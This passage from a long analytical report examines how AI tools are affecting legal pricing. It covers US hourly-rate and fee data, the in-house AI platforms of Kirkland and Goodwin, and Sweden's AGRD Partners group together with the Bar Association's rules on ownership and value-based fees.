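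Invoice data also suggest that fixed prices are uncommon. LexisNexis' *2026 Trends Report* (2026), which covers work that law firms did in 2025, puts the average use of alternative fee arrangements at 8.3%. That term covers nearly everything except ordinary hourly billing, including capped fees and fees that depend on success, so the share of work done at a fixed price must be lower. The arrangements are most common in employment law, where 27% of matters use them, and in intellectual property, at 22%. Both fields produce many similar matters whose cost a firm can predict. Kris Satkunas of CounselLink, the LexisNexis business that collects the invoices, told 3 Geeks and a Law Blog (2026) that the use of alternative fees has barely changed for years, though she thinks AI may finally force a change. All these figures predate the banks' demands, so they can't show whether the demands are working.

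Hourly rates are rising fast. In the first quarter of 2026, the rates that clients agreed to pay the 100 largest US firms were 9.8% higher than a year earlier, according to Thomson Reuters' *Law Firm Financial Index Q1 2026* (2026). The largest of these firms raised theirs by more than 12%, and midsize firms by 5.3%. In August, Thomson Reuters' *Q2 2026 LFFI* (2026) described record pricing, strong demand and a market that was speeding up, although the company had warned in January that forecasts pointed to a contraction by the middle of the year.

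Associates at the largest US firms now cost $798 an hour on average, up 33% since 2023. HRD takes this figure from Persuit, whose software helps companies run tenders for legal work. At that rate, 75 associate hours cost about as much as 100 did in 2023, roughly $60,000. So if AI cuts a 100-hour job by 20%, the firm can truthfully report the time saved to Goldman and still bill $63,840, more than the job cost in 2023.

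Discounts can also hide the increase. Thomson Reuters found that the largest firms are raising their list prices faster than the rates clients actually pay, so clients get bigger discounts on higher prices. For example, using invented figures, if a partner's list price rises from $1,000 to $1,110 an hour and the client's discount grows from 8% to 9%, the client pays $1,010 an hour instead of $920, an increase of 9.8%.

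It is unclear whether AI is lowering any large client's bills, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI, Billing Emerge as Crossroads for Texas Law Firms and Clients* (2026). Two leaders of the large firm Norton Rose Fulbright told Bloomberg Law that on hourly matters, any time AI saves "passes to the client". They also said they expect their lawyers to spend that time on more valuable work, either for other clients or on the same matter. If the lawyers spend it on the same matter, the firm bills the client for those hours, so the client saves no money, though it may get better advice.

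### Little sign of work moving to AI law firms

Nobody has published figures on how much work clients have moved from large firms to AI law firms, but the amount is almost certainly small. General Legal's revenue of $2 million a year is less than a thousandth of Goodwin's. In the LexisNexis data, about 100 large firms still receive 51.2% of what companies spend on outside lawyers. Thomson Reuters found considerable evidence that clients have been shifting work to smaller and cheaper firms, but that trend had weakened by early 2026, when midsize firms' workload was growing more slowly than that of the 200 largest firms.

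Blackstone and Bain Capital, the best-known financial firms associated with an AI law firm, are investors in Norm Law's software affiliate. Their support is therefore weaker evidence of market demand than a contract from a bank with no stake would be.

AI law firms also give clients limited leverage over large firms. Citigroup can't credibly threaten to give a billion-dollar financing to a firm with 14 lawyers that mostly reviews sales contracts, but it can threaten to hire another large firm or do the routine part itself. Harris-Davison reports in *Law firms' billing model faces disruption as clients turn to AI* (2026) that corporate clients are increasingly doing the routine work themselves.

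Units like LegalEdge may be a bigger problem for AI law firms than for the large firms. A company with its own lawyers and a good AI model can review its own supplier contracts, the same work General Legal sells for $500. It is less likely to handle a hostile takeover alone. General Legal's best customers may therefore be companies with too few contracts to justify hiring a lawyer.

### Kirkland's $500 million platform

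Kirkland announced in late May 2026 that it would spend $500 million on its own AI platform. That is less than 8% of the firm's 2025 net income, or about $840,000 per equity partner. According to LawFuel's *BigLaw's AI Arms Race* (2026), Jon Ballis, the firm's chair, said the idea was to take "the collective intelligence of our institution" and make it available throughout the firm. Any competitor can buy the same software from Harvey, but not Kirkland's past deals or its senior partners' judgment.

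The first tool is for private equity fundraising, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Details on Kirkland's $500 Million AI Project* (2026). Kirkland is developing it with Palantir, a company that builds data analysis software for governments and large businesses. According to Harris-Davison's *Kirkland & Ellis partners with Palantir for AI-driven private equity work* (2026), the tool will track the agreements between private equity firms and their investors, monitor compliance with them, draft side agreements and help document new funds. It will also help with continuation vehicles, in which a private equity firm sells companies from one of its funds to another. More than a thousand Kirkland lawyers are to use it.

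When a private equity firm raises a fund, large investors often negotiate side agreements with special terms, such as a lower fee or the right to stay out of certain investments. Some of these agreements also entitle an investor to better terms that others receive. In a hypothetical fund with 200 investors and 15 special terms each, the lawyers would have 3,000 promises to compare, and the fund would have to keep them for about a decade. Associates have traditionally done much of this comparison, billed by the hour.

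Kirkland's lawyers could also check the firm's earlier agreements to see what a particular pension fund accepted last time. But the firm learned many of those terms while working for other clients, so it faces the same confidentiality problem as an AI law firm whose software learns from its cases.

Ballis said Kirkland would "lean into" value-based pricing, according to LawFuel's *Kirkland's $500 Million AI Bet Isn't About Speed* (2026). This is milder than the headline of LawFuel's August article, which presents the project as an attempt to kill the billable hour. Under value-based pricing, the fee depends on what the work is worth to the client, which can be more than the hourly bill. If a manager can close a $10 billion fund a month earlier, Kirkland could argue for a higher fee even if the work took fewer hours.

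Erica Berthou, a partner in Kirkland's investment funds practice, told the press that the tool would make fundraising faster and more efficient. Neither she nor Ballis promised lower prices. Both share in the firm's success and were promoting the project, so it would have been natural for them to make that promise if the firm had intended to.

### Goodwin's venture financing tool

Goodwin plans to spend about $25 million a year, just under 1% of its revenue, on buying and developing AI, according to Goodwin's *Law Firms Seek Bespoke Differences in Legal AI* (2026). That is much less than Kirkland's half a billion dollars, but most firms have spent far less than Goodwin plans to. Bloomberg Law's *Here Is How Big Law Is Preparing to Pay* describes an earlier Citi survey, which found that firms spent 0.11% of their revenue on generative AI. For Goodwin, that share would be about $3 million.

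In August 2026 Goodwin introduced the first tool it had built itself, for venture capital financings. Six associates left their normal legal work to build it, according to Goodwin (2026), which draws on reports by Law.com and Bloomberg Law. They described what they wanted in ordinary language to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the finished product runs on a modified version of Anthropic's Claude. It connects to Regina OS, a shared platform named after a former chair of the firm. Goodwin (2026) says Regina OS gives each new tool secure access to the firm's data and expertise, so its developers don't have to start from scratch.

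By the end of the year, Goodwin hopes to have 100 lawyers building such tools full time, alongside about 100 engineers, designers and other staff. If each lawyer would otherwise bill 1,800 hours a year at the $798 average for associates, Goodwin would give up about $144 million a year in fees, nearly six times the announced budget of $25 million. The loss would be smaller if colleagues with spare time took over their work. Still, a firm that charged only for finished documents could much more easily take lawyers off client work, because it would lose no billable hours.

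Goodwin introduced the tool two months before the news of Leon Johnson's move to Omnilex, and the tool covers one of the three services he plans to start with there. Goodwin already has many start-ups and their investors as clients. Omnilex has its own software, Johnson's contacts and fixed prices.

Goodwin could adopt fixed prices at any time, which would let it profit from the hours its tool saves. Omnilex would then have to compete on price with a much better-known firm.

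Eric Tan, Goodwin's chief digital and technology officer, talks about speed and value rather than price. He told Law360 that private equity and venture capital clients are "looking for more speed" and that an AI-native Goodwin would have the same number of lawyers "delivering substantially more value". Tan runs the programme and needs those lawyers to use it, so he would be unlikely to tell them that it might eliminate their jobs. His forecast also depends on clients having enough extra work to keep everyone busy.

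### Other large firms and their suppliers

Ropes & Gray is developing a tool with OpenAI for due diligence, the checks a buyer makes before acquiring a company. It has also extended its AI training scheme to junior lawyers in Europe, and LawFuel points out that clients don't pay for those hours. Latham & Watkins relies more than Kirkland does on outside tools and training.

Norton Rose has about 1,000 licences for AI tools and says two-thirds of its lawyers use the technology regularly. Its leaders call fixed fees a possible "win-win". That makes it more open about pricing than Kirkland or Goodwin, although it hasn't said how much of its work it does for a fixed fee.

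Firms that don't build their own software can buy it from Harvey or Legora, and even Goodwin uses Legora alongside ChatGPT and Claude. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced Astra for Law, a version of its GPT-6 Astra model with added context for legal work. Sullivan & Cromwell, Latham and Ropes & Gray are among the firms working with OpenAI on legal technology, according to Lewallen (2026), *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, with early access for select firms*.

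These tools cost little compared with the lawyers who use them. Greg Lambert of the Texas firm Jackson Walker told Bloomberg Law that firms pay between $50 and $350 per lawyer per month. Even at the top of that range, a year's subscription costs about as much as five hours of an associate's time at $798 an hour. AZA, a Houston litigation firm with a team of about 60, has bought Harvey for about 75% of its lawyers and treats it as overhead.

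AI suppliers have no reason to favour either kind of law firm. OpenAI works with Ropes & Gray and with AT&T, which wants to send less work to firms like Ropes. Max Junestrand, Legora's chief executive, recommends pricing by use or by outcome, both for Legora's clients and for those clients' own clients. Legora would benefit, because law firms that charge by outcome would have a strong reason to buy software that saves hours.

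### Can large firms switch?

Doubters point first to the partners' income. Grossman told the Financial Times that top lawyers' pay has long depended on associates billing long hours, and that this model is now "extraordinarily unstable". Croley thinks smaller firms may have an advantage because they depend less on this model. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI and law at the University of Texas, expects "upstart, AI-forward law firms" to take business from firms that refuse to change. Unlike Grossman and Croley, who want lower bills, Frazier has no obvious commercial interest.

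The data give them some support. In the last quarter of 2025, associate leverage reached 1.55, its highest in 17 years, according to Thomson Reuters. Firms were relying more on associates just as AI was becoming able to do associates' work. In the leverage example near the start, the partners lose most of their profit if hours halve and nothing else changes.

The other side replies that large firms have the clients, data and money, and can buy or build the same tools as any start-up. Ballis and Tan hold this view, as does Ilona Logvinova, chief AI officer of Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, who told Law360 that large firms can be AI-native without employing fewer lawyers. All three work at large firms and have an interest in defending them. But their firms are spending substantial sums, and Kirkland's partners have agreed to a project that takes a noticeable share of their profit. This weakens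 the argument that partners will never pay for technology out of their own income.

Large firms can clearly adopt the tools, but it is less clear that they will cut prices, and so far they haven't had to. The record leverage supports both sides, because it also means that clients were still buying the associate hours. Thomson Reuters found that firms were increasing both technology spending and headcount, and described AI's effect so far as "additive rather than substitutive". A firm has little reason to experiment with fixed prices if its clients accept a 10% increase in hourly rates every year.

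Gretta Rusanow, who advises law firms at Citi, expects a compromise in which firms charge fixed fees for routine work and bill by the hour for complex work. Law firms are her clients, so she has less reason than Meshel to predict a collapse in their income. She told the Financial Times that no formal, firm-wide shift to alternative fees had happened yet.

Such a compromise might not save clients much for long. In the invented example below, 30% of the bill for a $1 million deal is for routine work, and a fixed price cuts the cost of that work by 70%.

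| Case | Routine work | Complex work | Total bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything by the hour | $300,000 | $700,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Fixed price for routine work | $90,000 | $700,000 | $790,000 |
| The same, after three years of 9.8% rises in hourly rates | $90,000 | $927,000 | $1,017,000 |

The client saves 21% at first. Three years later it pays slightly more than it did at the start, although billing everything by the hour would by then have cost $1.32 million. The firm has lowered its price for the work that an AI law firm could do and recovered the money on the rest. To prevent this, a client would have to negotiate the whole bill, as Morgan Stanley and Citigroup say they intend to do.

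Mike Schmidtberger, Norm Law's chairman, expects AI law firms and large firms to coexist. He has good reasons to say so, because he recruits from large firms and Norm Law needs somewhere to send work it can't do. He is probably right for now about most of the market, since General Legal and Kirkland rarely want the same client. Private equity funds are an exception. Kirkland chose fund formation for its first tool, and John Budetti, formerly of Kirkland, now co-leads that work at Norm Law.

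## What is being tried in Sweden

Six Swedish law firms took money from an investor and formed a group called AGRD Partners. They are smaller than Kirkland and Goodwin, which can pay for AI out of their own profits. Colliander presents AGRD as a clear Swedish counterpart to the American AI law firms. Many of its lawyers had to give up their professional title, while Johnson and the other American partners could keep theirs.

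### Anyone may sell legal advice, but only some may call themselves advokat

In Sweden, anyone may sell legal advice, call themselves a lawyer or represent another person in court, with or without a law degree, according to *The Swedish Bar Association*, the association's own account from around 2003. But only the association's members may use the title *advokat*, and it is a crime for anyone else to use it. To join, a lawyer must pass the exams required of a judge, do several years of legal work and pass the association's own exam.

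The title "advokat" gives clients several protections. An advokat has a legal duty of secrecy and can be prosecuted for breaking it. *Lag om ändring i rättegångsbalken* (Svensk författningssamling, 2019), an amendment to the Code of Judicial Procedure, allows only the Chancellor of Justice to prosecute, and only when the public interest calls for it. A client can also complain to the association's disciplinary committee, which has eleven members, three of them appointed by the government. The penalties are a reminder, a warning, a fine or expulsion, which also takes away the title, as the Supreme Court explains in *Ö 5910-20*. Advokats must also have insurance.

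Only advokats may own shares in an advokat firm or sit on its board, according to *Vägledande regler med kommentarer* (2016), the association's rules of conduct with commentary. As an exception, a chief executive who isn't an advokat may own less than 10% of the firm with the association's permission, but must hand the shares to the other owners on leaving.

An advokat can normally be employed only by another advokat or an advokat firm. The charter of the Swedish Bar Association (2016) applies the same principle to new members. A lawyer at an investor-owned firm therefore can't keep the title just by owning no shares.

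Unlike in most of the US, a venture capital fund can own a Swedish company that gives legal advice, as long as the company's lawyers aren't advokats. So General Legal could open in Stockholm without an MSO or a special licence.

An advokat firm would have more trouble copying the American structure, in which lawyers own the law firm and investors own a separate company beside it. The 2016 rules don't let an advokat firm share a brand with a business that isn't one, so paired names like Norm Law and Norm Ai would probably break them. With few exceptions, it also can't share premises or equipment with outsiders if that puts clients' secrets at risk. It might break that rule if a management services organization (MSO) ran its document systems.

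### How AGRD Partners arose

AGRD launched in summer 2025 with six business law firms: Allié, Born, Morris Law, Next, Synch and TM & Partners. The group had about 250 staff and was one of the ten largest legal businesses in Sweden by revenue, according to Legal Futures' *PE in the law expands to Sweden as six firms join new group*. A fund run by the Danish private equity firm Axcel owns a majority of the group. The firms' partners reinvested in it, so they also gain if its value rises.

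Maria-Pia Hope, a former managing partner of the large Swedish firm Vinge, chaired the group's board at its launch and is now its chief executive. In Legal Futures' *PE-backed Swedish law firm group eyes UK expansion*, a 2026 interview, she says mid-sized firms were wondering "how to get your arms around the rapid development in AI and legal tech". This was a key reason for creating the group, and she says the firms needed expertise as well as money. Morris Law says the group is investing in innovation, technology and training. Each firm keeps its own name and much of its independence.

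About 130 advokats had to leave the Bar Association. That would have been about 3% of its membership around 2003, when it had a little over 4,100 members. The association was growing fast at the time, so the share today is probably smaller. The 130 are ten times as many as the former large-firm partners known to have joined American AI law firms, although many of them were probably not partners.

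Two more firms joined the group at the start of 2026. Wigge mainly handles transactions, and Bokwall Rislund specialises in competition law and public procurement, according to Solicitors Journal's *AGRD Partners strengthens presence in Sweden*. Hope told Legal Futures that the group was now the country's fifth-largest legal services organisation. It plans to expand to the other Nordic countries and later to England.

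On 1 September 2026, Setterwalls (2026), one of Sweden's largest business law firms, announced that its Malmö office was leaving to join AGRD. Eriksson reported in *Efter Dagens Juridiks avslöjande* (2026) that the office became Ascente Law, which will operate as an independent firm under its own name. The deal was AGRD's largest investment so far and big enough for the parties to notify the Swedish Competition Authority, according to Eriksson's *Setterwalls om AGRD-affären* (2026).

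Colliander's *Setterwalls Malmökontor går till riskkapitalägda AGRD* (2026) reports in its summary line that 70 lawyers are leaving the profession of advokat and the bar association. The number who gave up the title may be lower, because business law firms usually also employ younger lawyers who haven't qualified for it. Colliander adds that Setterwalls' office was the second in Malmö to break away from a national firm in a short time.

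AGRD's firms also recruit individuals. In October, Next Law hired two advokats from Walthon, including Walthon's founder. Walthon had announced just over a week earlier that it would merge with another firm (Eriksson, *Grundaren lämnar för AGRD efter besked om sammanslagning*, 2026), so the merger may have influenced them more than anything AGRD offered.

Other firms are investing in the traditional model. Magnusson merged with Gro, which advises growing companies and their investors, and the two firms described the merger as an investment in the advokat firm, according to Colliander's *Byråer går samman* (2026).

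### What clients and lawyers lose and gain

A client who stays with an AGRD firm loses the protections that come with the title "advokat". AGRD has written its own code of conduct, and a client can require secrecy and insurance in the contract. If a lawyer then reveals a secret, the client can sue. But the client can no longer complain to the Bar Association's disciplinary committee, and the lawyer is not covered by the rule that makes an advokat's breach of secrecy a matter for the Chancellor of Justice.

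In *Samfundets uppmaning* (Karpmyr, 2026), Mia Edwall Insulander, the association's secretary general, says that the codes of investor-owned firms can't be equated with the advokats' rules. The main difference is who enforces them. AGRD wrote its own code, can change it, and has a financial interest in keeping a lawyer who brings in a lot of work. The association can expel a member without losing revenue from that member's work.

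The lawyers lose some kinds of work, though fewer than one might expect. Courts very rarely appoint anyone other than an advokat to defend criminal cases, but business lawyers seldom want that work. Stock exchange listings mattered more to AGRD. Nasdaq Stockholm, the main Swedish exchange, used to let only members of the association work on listings, but it changed the rule so that AGRD's firms could continue. Hope says the exchange welcomed more competition but thought it important that AGRD had a code of conduct.

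Hope also says that the firms' loss of clients has been "extremely minimal". That is plausible, since clients often follow a particular lawyer, but Hope is promoting the group to firms that it wants to buy. Some clients may also not have understood the change. Edwall Insulander worries that people don't properly understand the difference between an advokat firm and other firms of lawyers, and wants advokats to do more to explain it. As secretary general, Edwall Insulander has an interest in saying so, because the association loses members when firms join AGRD. But if the worry is justified, the clients who stayed didn't necessarily decide that they could do without the title.

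In return, the lawyers get capital for projects that pay off slowly. In an invented example, ten partners spend 20 million kronor of their firm's profit on software, which then raises profit by 6 million kronor a year. Each partner pays 2 million and gets back 600,000 a year, so it takes more than three years to break even. A partner who retires after two years loses 800,000 kronor, whereas an outside investor who leaves then can sell its stake to someone who will pay for the later profits.

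Partners could solve this themselves by charging new partners for a share of the software, or by borrowing. Investors' patience is also limited, because private equity funds usually buy companies to resell them. AGRD will probably get a new owner at some point, and the lawyers who gave up their titles to work with Axcel may not get to choose that owner.

### AGRD is not clearly an AI law firm

Colliander doesn't say that AGRD uses software to write first drafts or that it charges fixed prices, and Hope mentions neither in the interview with Legal Futures. AGRD's firms may well use AI for drafting or agree on a fixed fee for some work, as many ordinary firms do.

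AGRD has more in common with Massumi + Consoli, the Los Angeles firm that sold a stake in its back office partly to pay for AI.

| | AGRD Partners | Massumi + Consoli | Omnilex's American practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Established firms | Established firm | New firm |
| What investors own | Most of the group | A stake in the back office | Shares in the technology company |
| Software writes the first draft | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
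| Fixed price | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Lawyers keep their professional title | No | Yes | Yes |

Omnilex can choose a price and a way of working before its American practice has any clients, whereas AGRD bought established firms with clients, staff and fee agreements, in a country where hourly billing is still most common. If AI halves the hours on that work and nothing else changes, AGRD's investor, Axcel, shares the partners' loss. Axcel therefore has a reason to want AGRD's firms to move to fixed prices, provided they can keep the prices up.

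*AGRD hyllas internationellt för sin innovativa affärsmodell* (Johansson, 2026) reports that the *Financial Times* has nominated AGRD for a 2026 award for innovative business models. But bringing outside owners into Swedish business law is an innovation even if AI does none of the drafting.

Fylgia, an advokat firm, is a clearer example of software doing legal work. With the technology entrepreneur Jens Nylander, it built its own AI service for the procedure in which creditors file their claims in a bankruptcy. Johansson (2026), in *Advokatbyråer borde vara bäst på att ta fram AI-lösningar*, reports that Fylgia plans more such services. Its advokat Markus Garfvé thinks law firms ought to be the best at developing AI for legal needs.

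Filing claims suits both AI and a fixed price because one bankruptcy can involve many similar documents. Fylgia is still an advokat firm, which shows that a firm can build such a tool without outside owners.

### The Bar Association's working group

After the firms left to form AGRD, the association set up a working group on business law, led by Emil Andersson, the association's vice chair and a partner at the firm Delphi. In June, Gräsberg (2026) reported in *Efter AGRD* that the board had approved four questions for the group, but named no other members and gave no deadline.

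The group is to suggest how value-based pricing can fit within the rules of conduct, and how advokats can better explain the value of their secrecy to clients. It will also examine which kinds of legal technology business, including the sale of AI tools, an advokat firm may run.

The other two questions concern conflicts of interest. One is whether to extend the rule on clients' informed consent, which can allow a firm to take work it would otherwise have to turn down. The association wants to help its members compete with foreign firms and legal consultants. The other is whether hiring junior lawyers, interns and summer trainees should create fewer conflicts.

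The largest firms had asked for some of these changes. Henrik Dock, managing partner of Mannheimer Swartling, said it would be very unfortunate if more and more business law moved from the association to start-ups giving AI advice, investor-owned firms or British and American firms. Dock and the firm's previous managing partner want a review of the consent rule. The changes would help Mannheimer Swartling win work, so its support doesn't show that clients would benefit.

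Selling AI tools is a problem for advokat firms because a company that runs one may not run any other business. According to the commentary to the 2016 rules, other activities could put the firm's finances or insurance at risk, and clients must know which company they have hired. Suppose Fylgia spent 5 million kronor on a tool and used it on 500 matters. The tool would cost 10,000 kronor per matter. If other firms paid to use it on another 4,500 matters, the cost would fall to 1,000 kronor per matter. Omnilex can spread its costs this way because it sells software as well as legal work.

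The group could reasonably allow such sales without changing the ownership ban. Cases in which a customer relies on the tool as legal advice are more difficult. If a company uses an advokat firm's software to write its own contracts, it may believe that an advokat is responsible for the result even though none has read it. The current rules allow only lawyers to assist the public independently, and an advokat must supervise a firm's junior lawyers. Software that sends advice straight to a client would be hard to reconcile with those rules.

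### Advokats may keep what AI saves

On 1 October 2026 the association's board answered much of the pricing question by adopting guidance that advokats in business law may charge value-based fees without a rule change, as Gräsberg reported in *Samfundet* (2026). Under the guidance, the skill needed to use AI well can be a reason to keep the fee the same even if the work takes less time.

In *AI och arvodet* (2026), the advokat Håkan Fohlin lists subscriptions, fixed or capped fees, and a basic fee with an extra payment for results or efficiency among the suitable arrangements. A firm may also charge different hourly rates for AI-assisted work and work led by an advokat. If the client has agreed to a fee that doesn't depend on time, the firm doesn't have to reduce it when AI saves hours, or report the hours at all. The fee must still be reasonable, but under the association's rules that has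 long depended on difficulty, skill and results as well as time.

In an invented example, a contract used to take ten hours at 4,000 kronor an hour and cost 40,000 kronor. AI cuts the work to four hours.

| Agreement with the client | Fee before AI | Fee with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hourly rate | 40,000 kr | 16,000 kr |
| Two AI-assisted hours at 8,000 kr and two others at 4,000 kr | n/a | 24,000 kr |
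| Fixed price | 40,000 kr | 40,000 kr |

The guidance does not support billing more hours than the lawyer worked, so under an ordinary hourly agreement the client gets the whole saving. Fohlin therefore advises advokats to discuss the fee model before their next assignment. The advice makes sense for the firm, but the client in the example should be wary, since a fixed price of 40,000 kronor is 24,000 more than the hourly bill would be.

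This position is close to that of the Virginia State Bar and more favorable to lawyers than the American Bar Association's Opinion 512. It also makes Goldman Sachs's question about time saved harder to ask in Sweden. A client that wants to know how many hours AI saved on a fixed-price job should have the contract require the firm to disclose it.

Fohlin says the disciplinary committee has often given considerable weight to the hours worked. The guidance should make advokats less afraid of losing a dispute over a fixed fee, which removes one possible obstacle to a Swedish advokat firm working like General Legal. Clients still have to want fixed fees, and Fohlin says many ask for hourly billing.

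The guidance doesn't cover work that the state pays for. A public defender who uses AI to search thousands of pages of evidence earns less if paid by the hour, and can't negotiate another arrangement with the client. In business law, Fohlin expects standard work to become cheaper and the most experienced advokats' hourly rates to rise.

### What the 89% figure covers

According to Colliander, 89% of partners at Swedish firms say their firm uses AI to some extent in legal work, up from 70% a year earlier. Colliander took the figures from Dagens PS, another Swedish business site, and doesn't say who carried out the survey or how many partners answered.

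"To some extent" could mean anything from one lawyer summarising emails to a firm whose software drafts every contract. The result also counts partners rather than firms, so one large firm where ten partners answered would count as much as ten small firms where one partner each answered. The figures suggest that AI has become normal in Swedish firms, but they don't measure how many firms have changed their staffing or prices.

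Colliander reported in *Advokatsamfundet satsar mer på AI med tre nya avtal* (2026) that the association has negotiated discounts for advokats with three more AI suppliers. Arkivia makes a case management system, Vesence an AI agent for Microsoft Office, and Blendow-Noxtua a legal AI platform. Blendow Group also publishes Dagens Juridik, the legal newspaper that published much of the reporting on AGRD and the association, so it has an interest in how quickly advokats adopt AI.

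The association has also issued guidelines on using AI. Johanna Näslund, a partner at the advokat firm Lindahl who helped write them, believes AI can make advice more efficient and accurate if lawyers have the right knowledge and set clear limits, according to Lindahl's *AI in legal practice*.

### Arguments over the ownership ban

Hope and Mikael Östman, AGRD's general counsel, argued in an opinion piece that ownership is irrelevant if Swedish business law is to stay competitive while AI changes the market. They think markets become stronger when the best ideas can compete, as Johansson reported in *AGRD* (2026). But AGRD's growth from six firms to nine in little more than a year, counting Ascente, suggests that the ban hasn't stopped its idea from competing. Still, the ban puts such firms at a disadvantage wherever a client or an institution insists on an advokat, as Nasdaq Stockholm did.

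The need for capital is also less obvious than AGRD suggests. At $350 per lawyer per month, the top of the range quoted for American firms, licences for all of the group's original 250 staff would cost about $1.05 million a year, which a business of that size can probably pay without an investor. Building its own tools and giving lawyers paid time to redesign their work would cost far more, and small firms may struggle to find people with the skills to do this. These difficulties are a better reason to join a group than to let investors own one, since member firms could also share the costs.

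Protecting clients is a more convincing reason to loosen the ban on outside owners. The ban is supposed to keep lawyers independent, but in Sweden a lawyer can avoid it by giving up the title of advokat. The clients of about 130 former advokats now have less protection, although the same people are advising them. If the bar association accepted firms with outside owners, it could require them to keep clients' information secret, carry insurance and submit to discipline. It could also restrict the owners, for example by forbidding them to see clients' documents or to set targets for how quickly lawyers review AI drafts.

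Defenders of the ban can reply that the same freedom makes the ban less harmful, because investors who want to sell legal advice in Sweden can already do so, and clients who want a lawyer without outside owners can look for the advokat title. If investors could own advokat firms, clients could no longer rely on the title for this. The association would also have to detect pressure that may never appear in writing, such as software that assigns lawyers more contracts than they can read properly. EU law allows Sweden to keep the ban, as the Halmer ruling confirmed.

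The association could test a smaller change first. Its board can already grant exemptions from the ownership rule, and according to the commentary these need not be limited to chief executives. The board could let a firm's head of technology own a few percent, which would help the firm recruit engineers without giving an investor control. This would not help AGRD, whose majority owner is a fund. None of the working group's four questions is about ownership, so AGRD's lawyers will probably be unable to use the title for some time.
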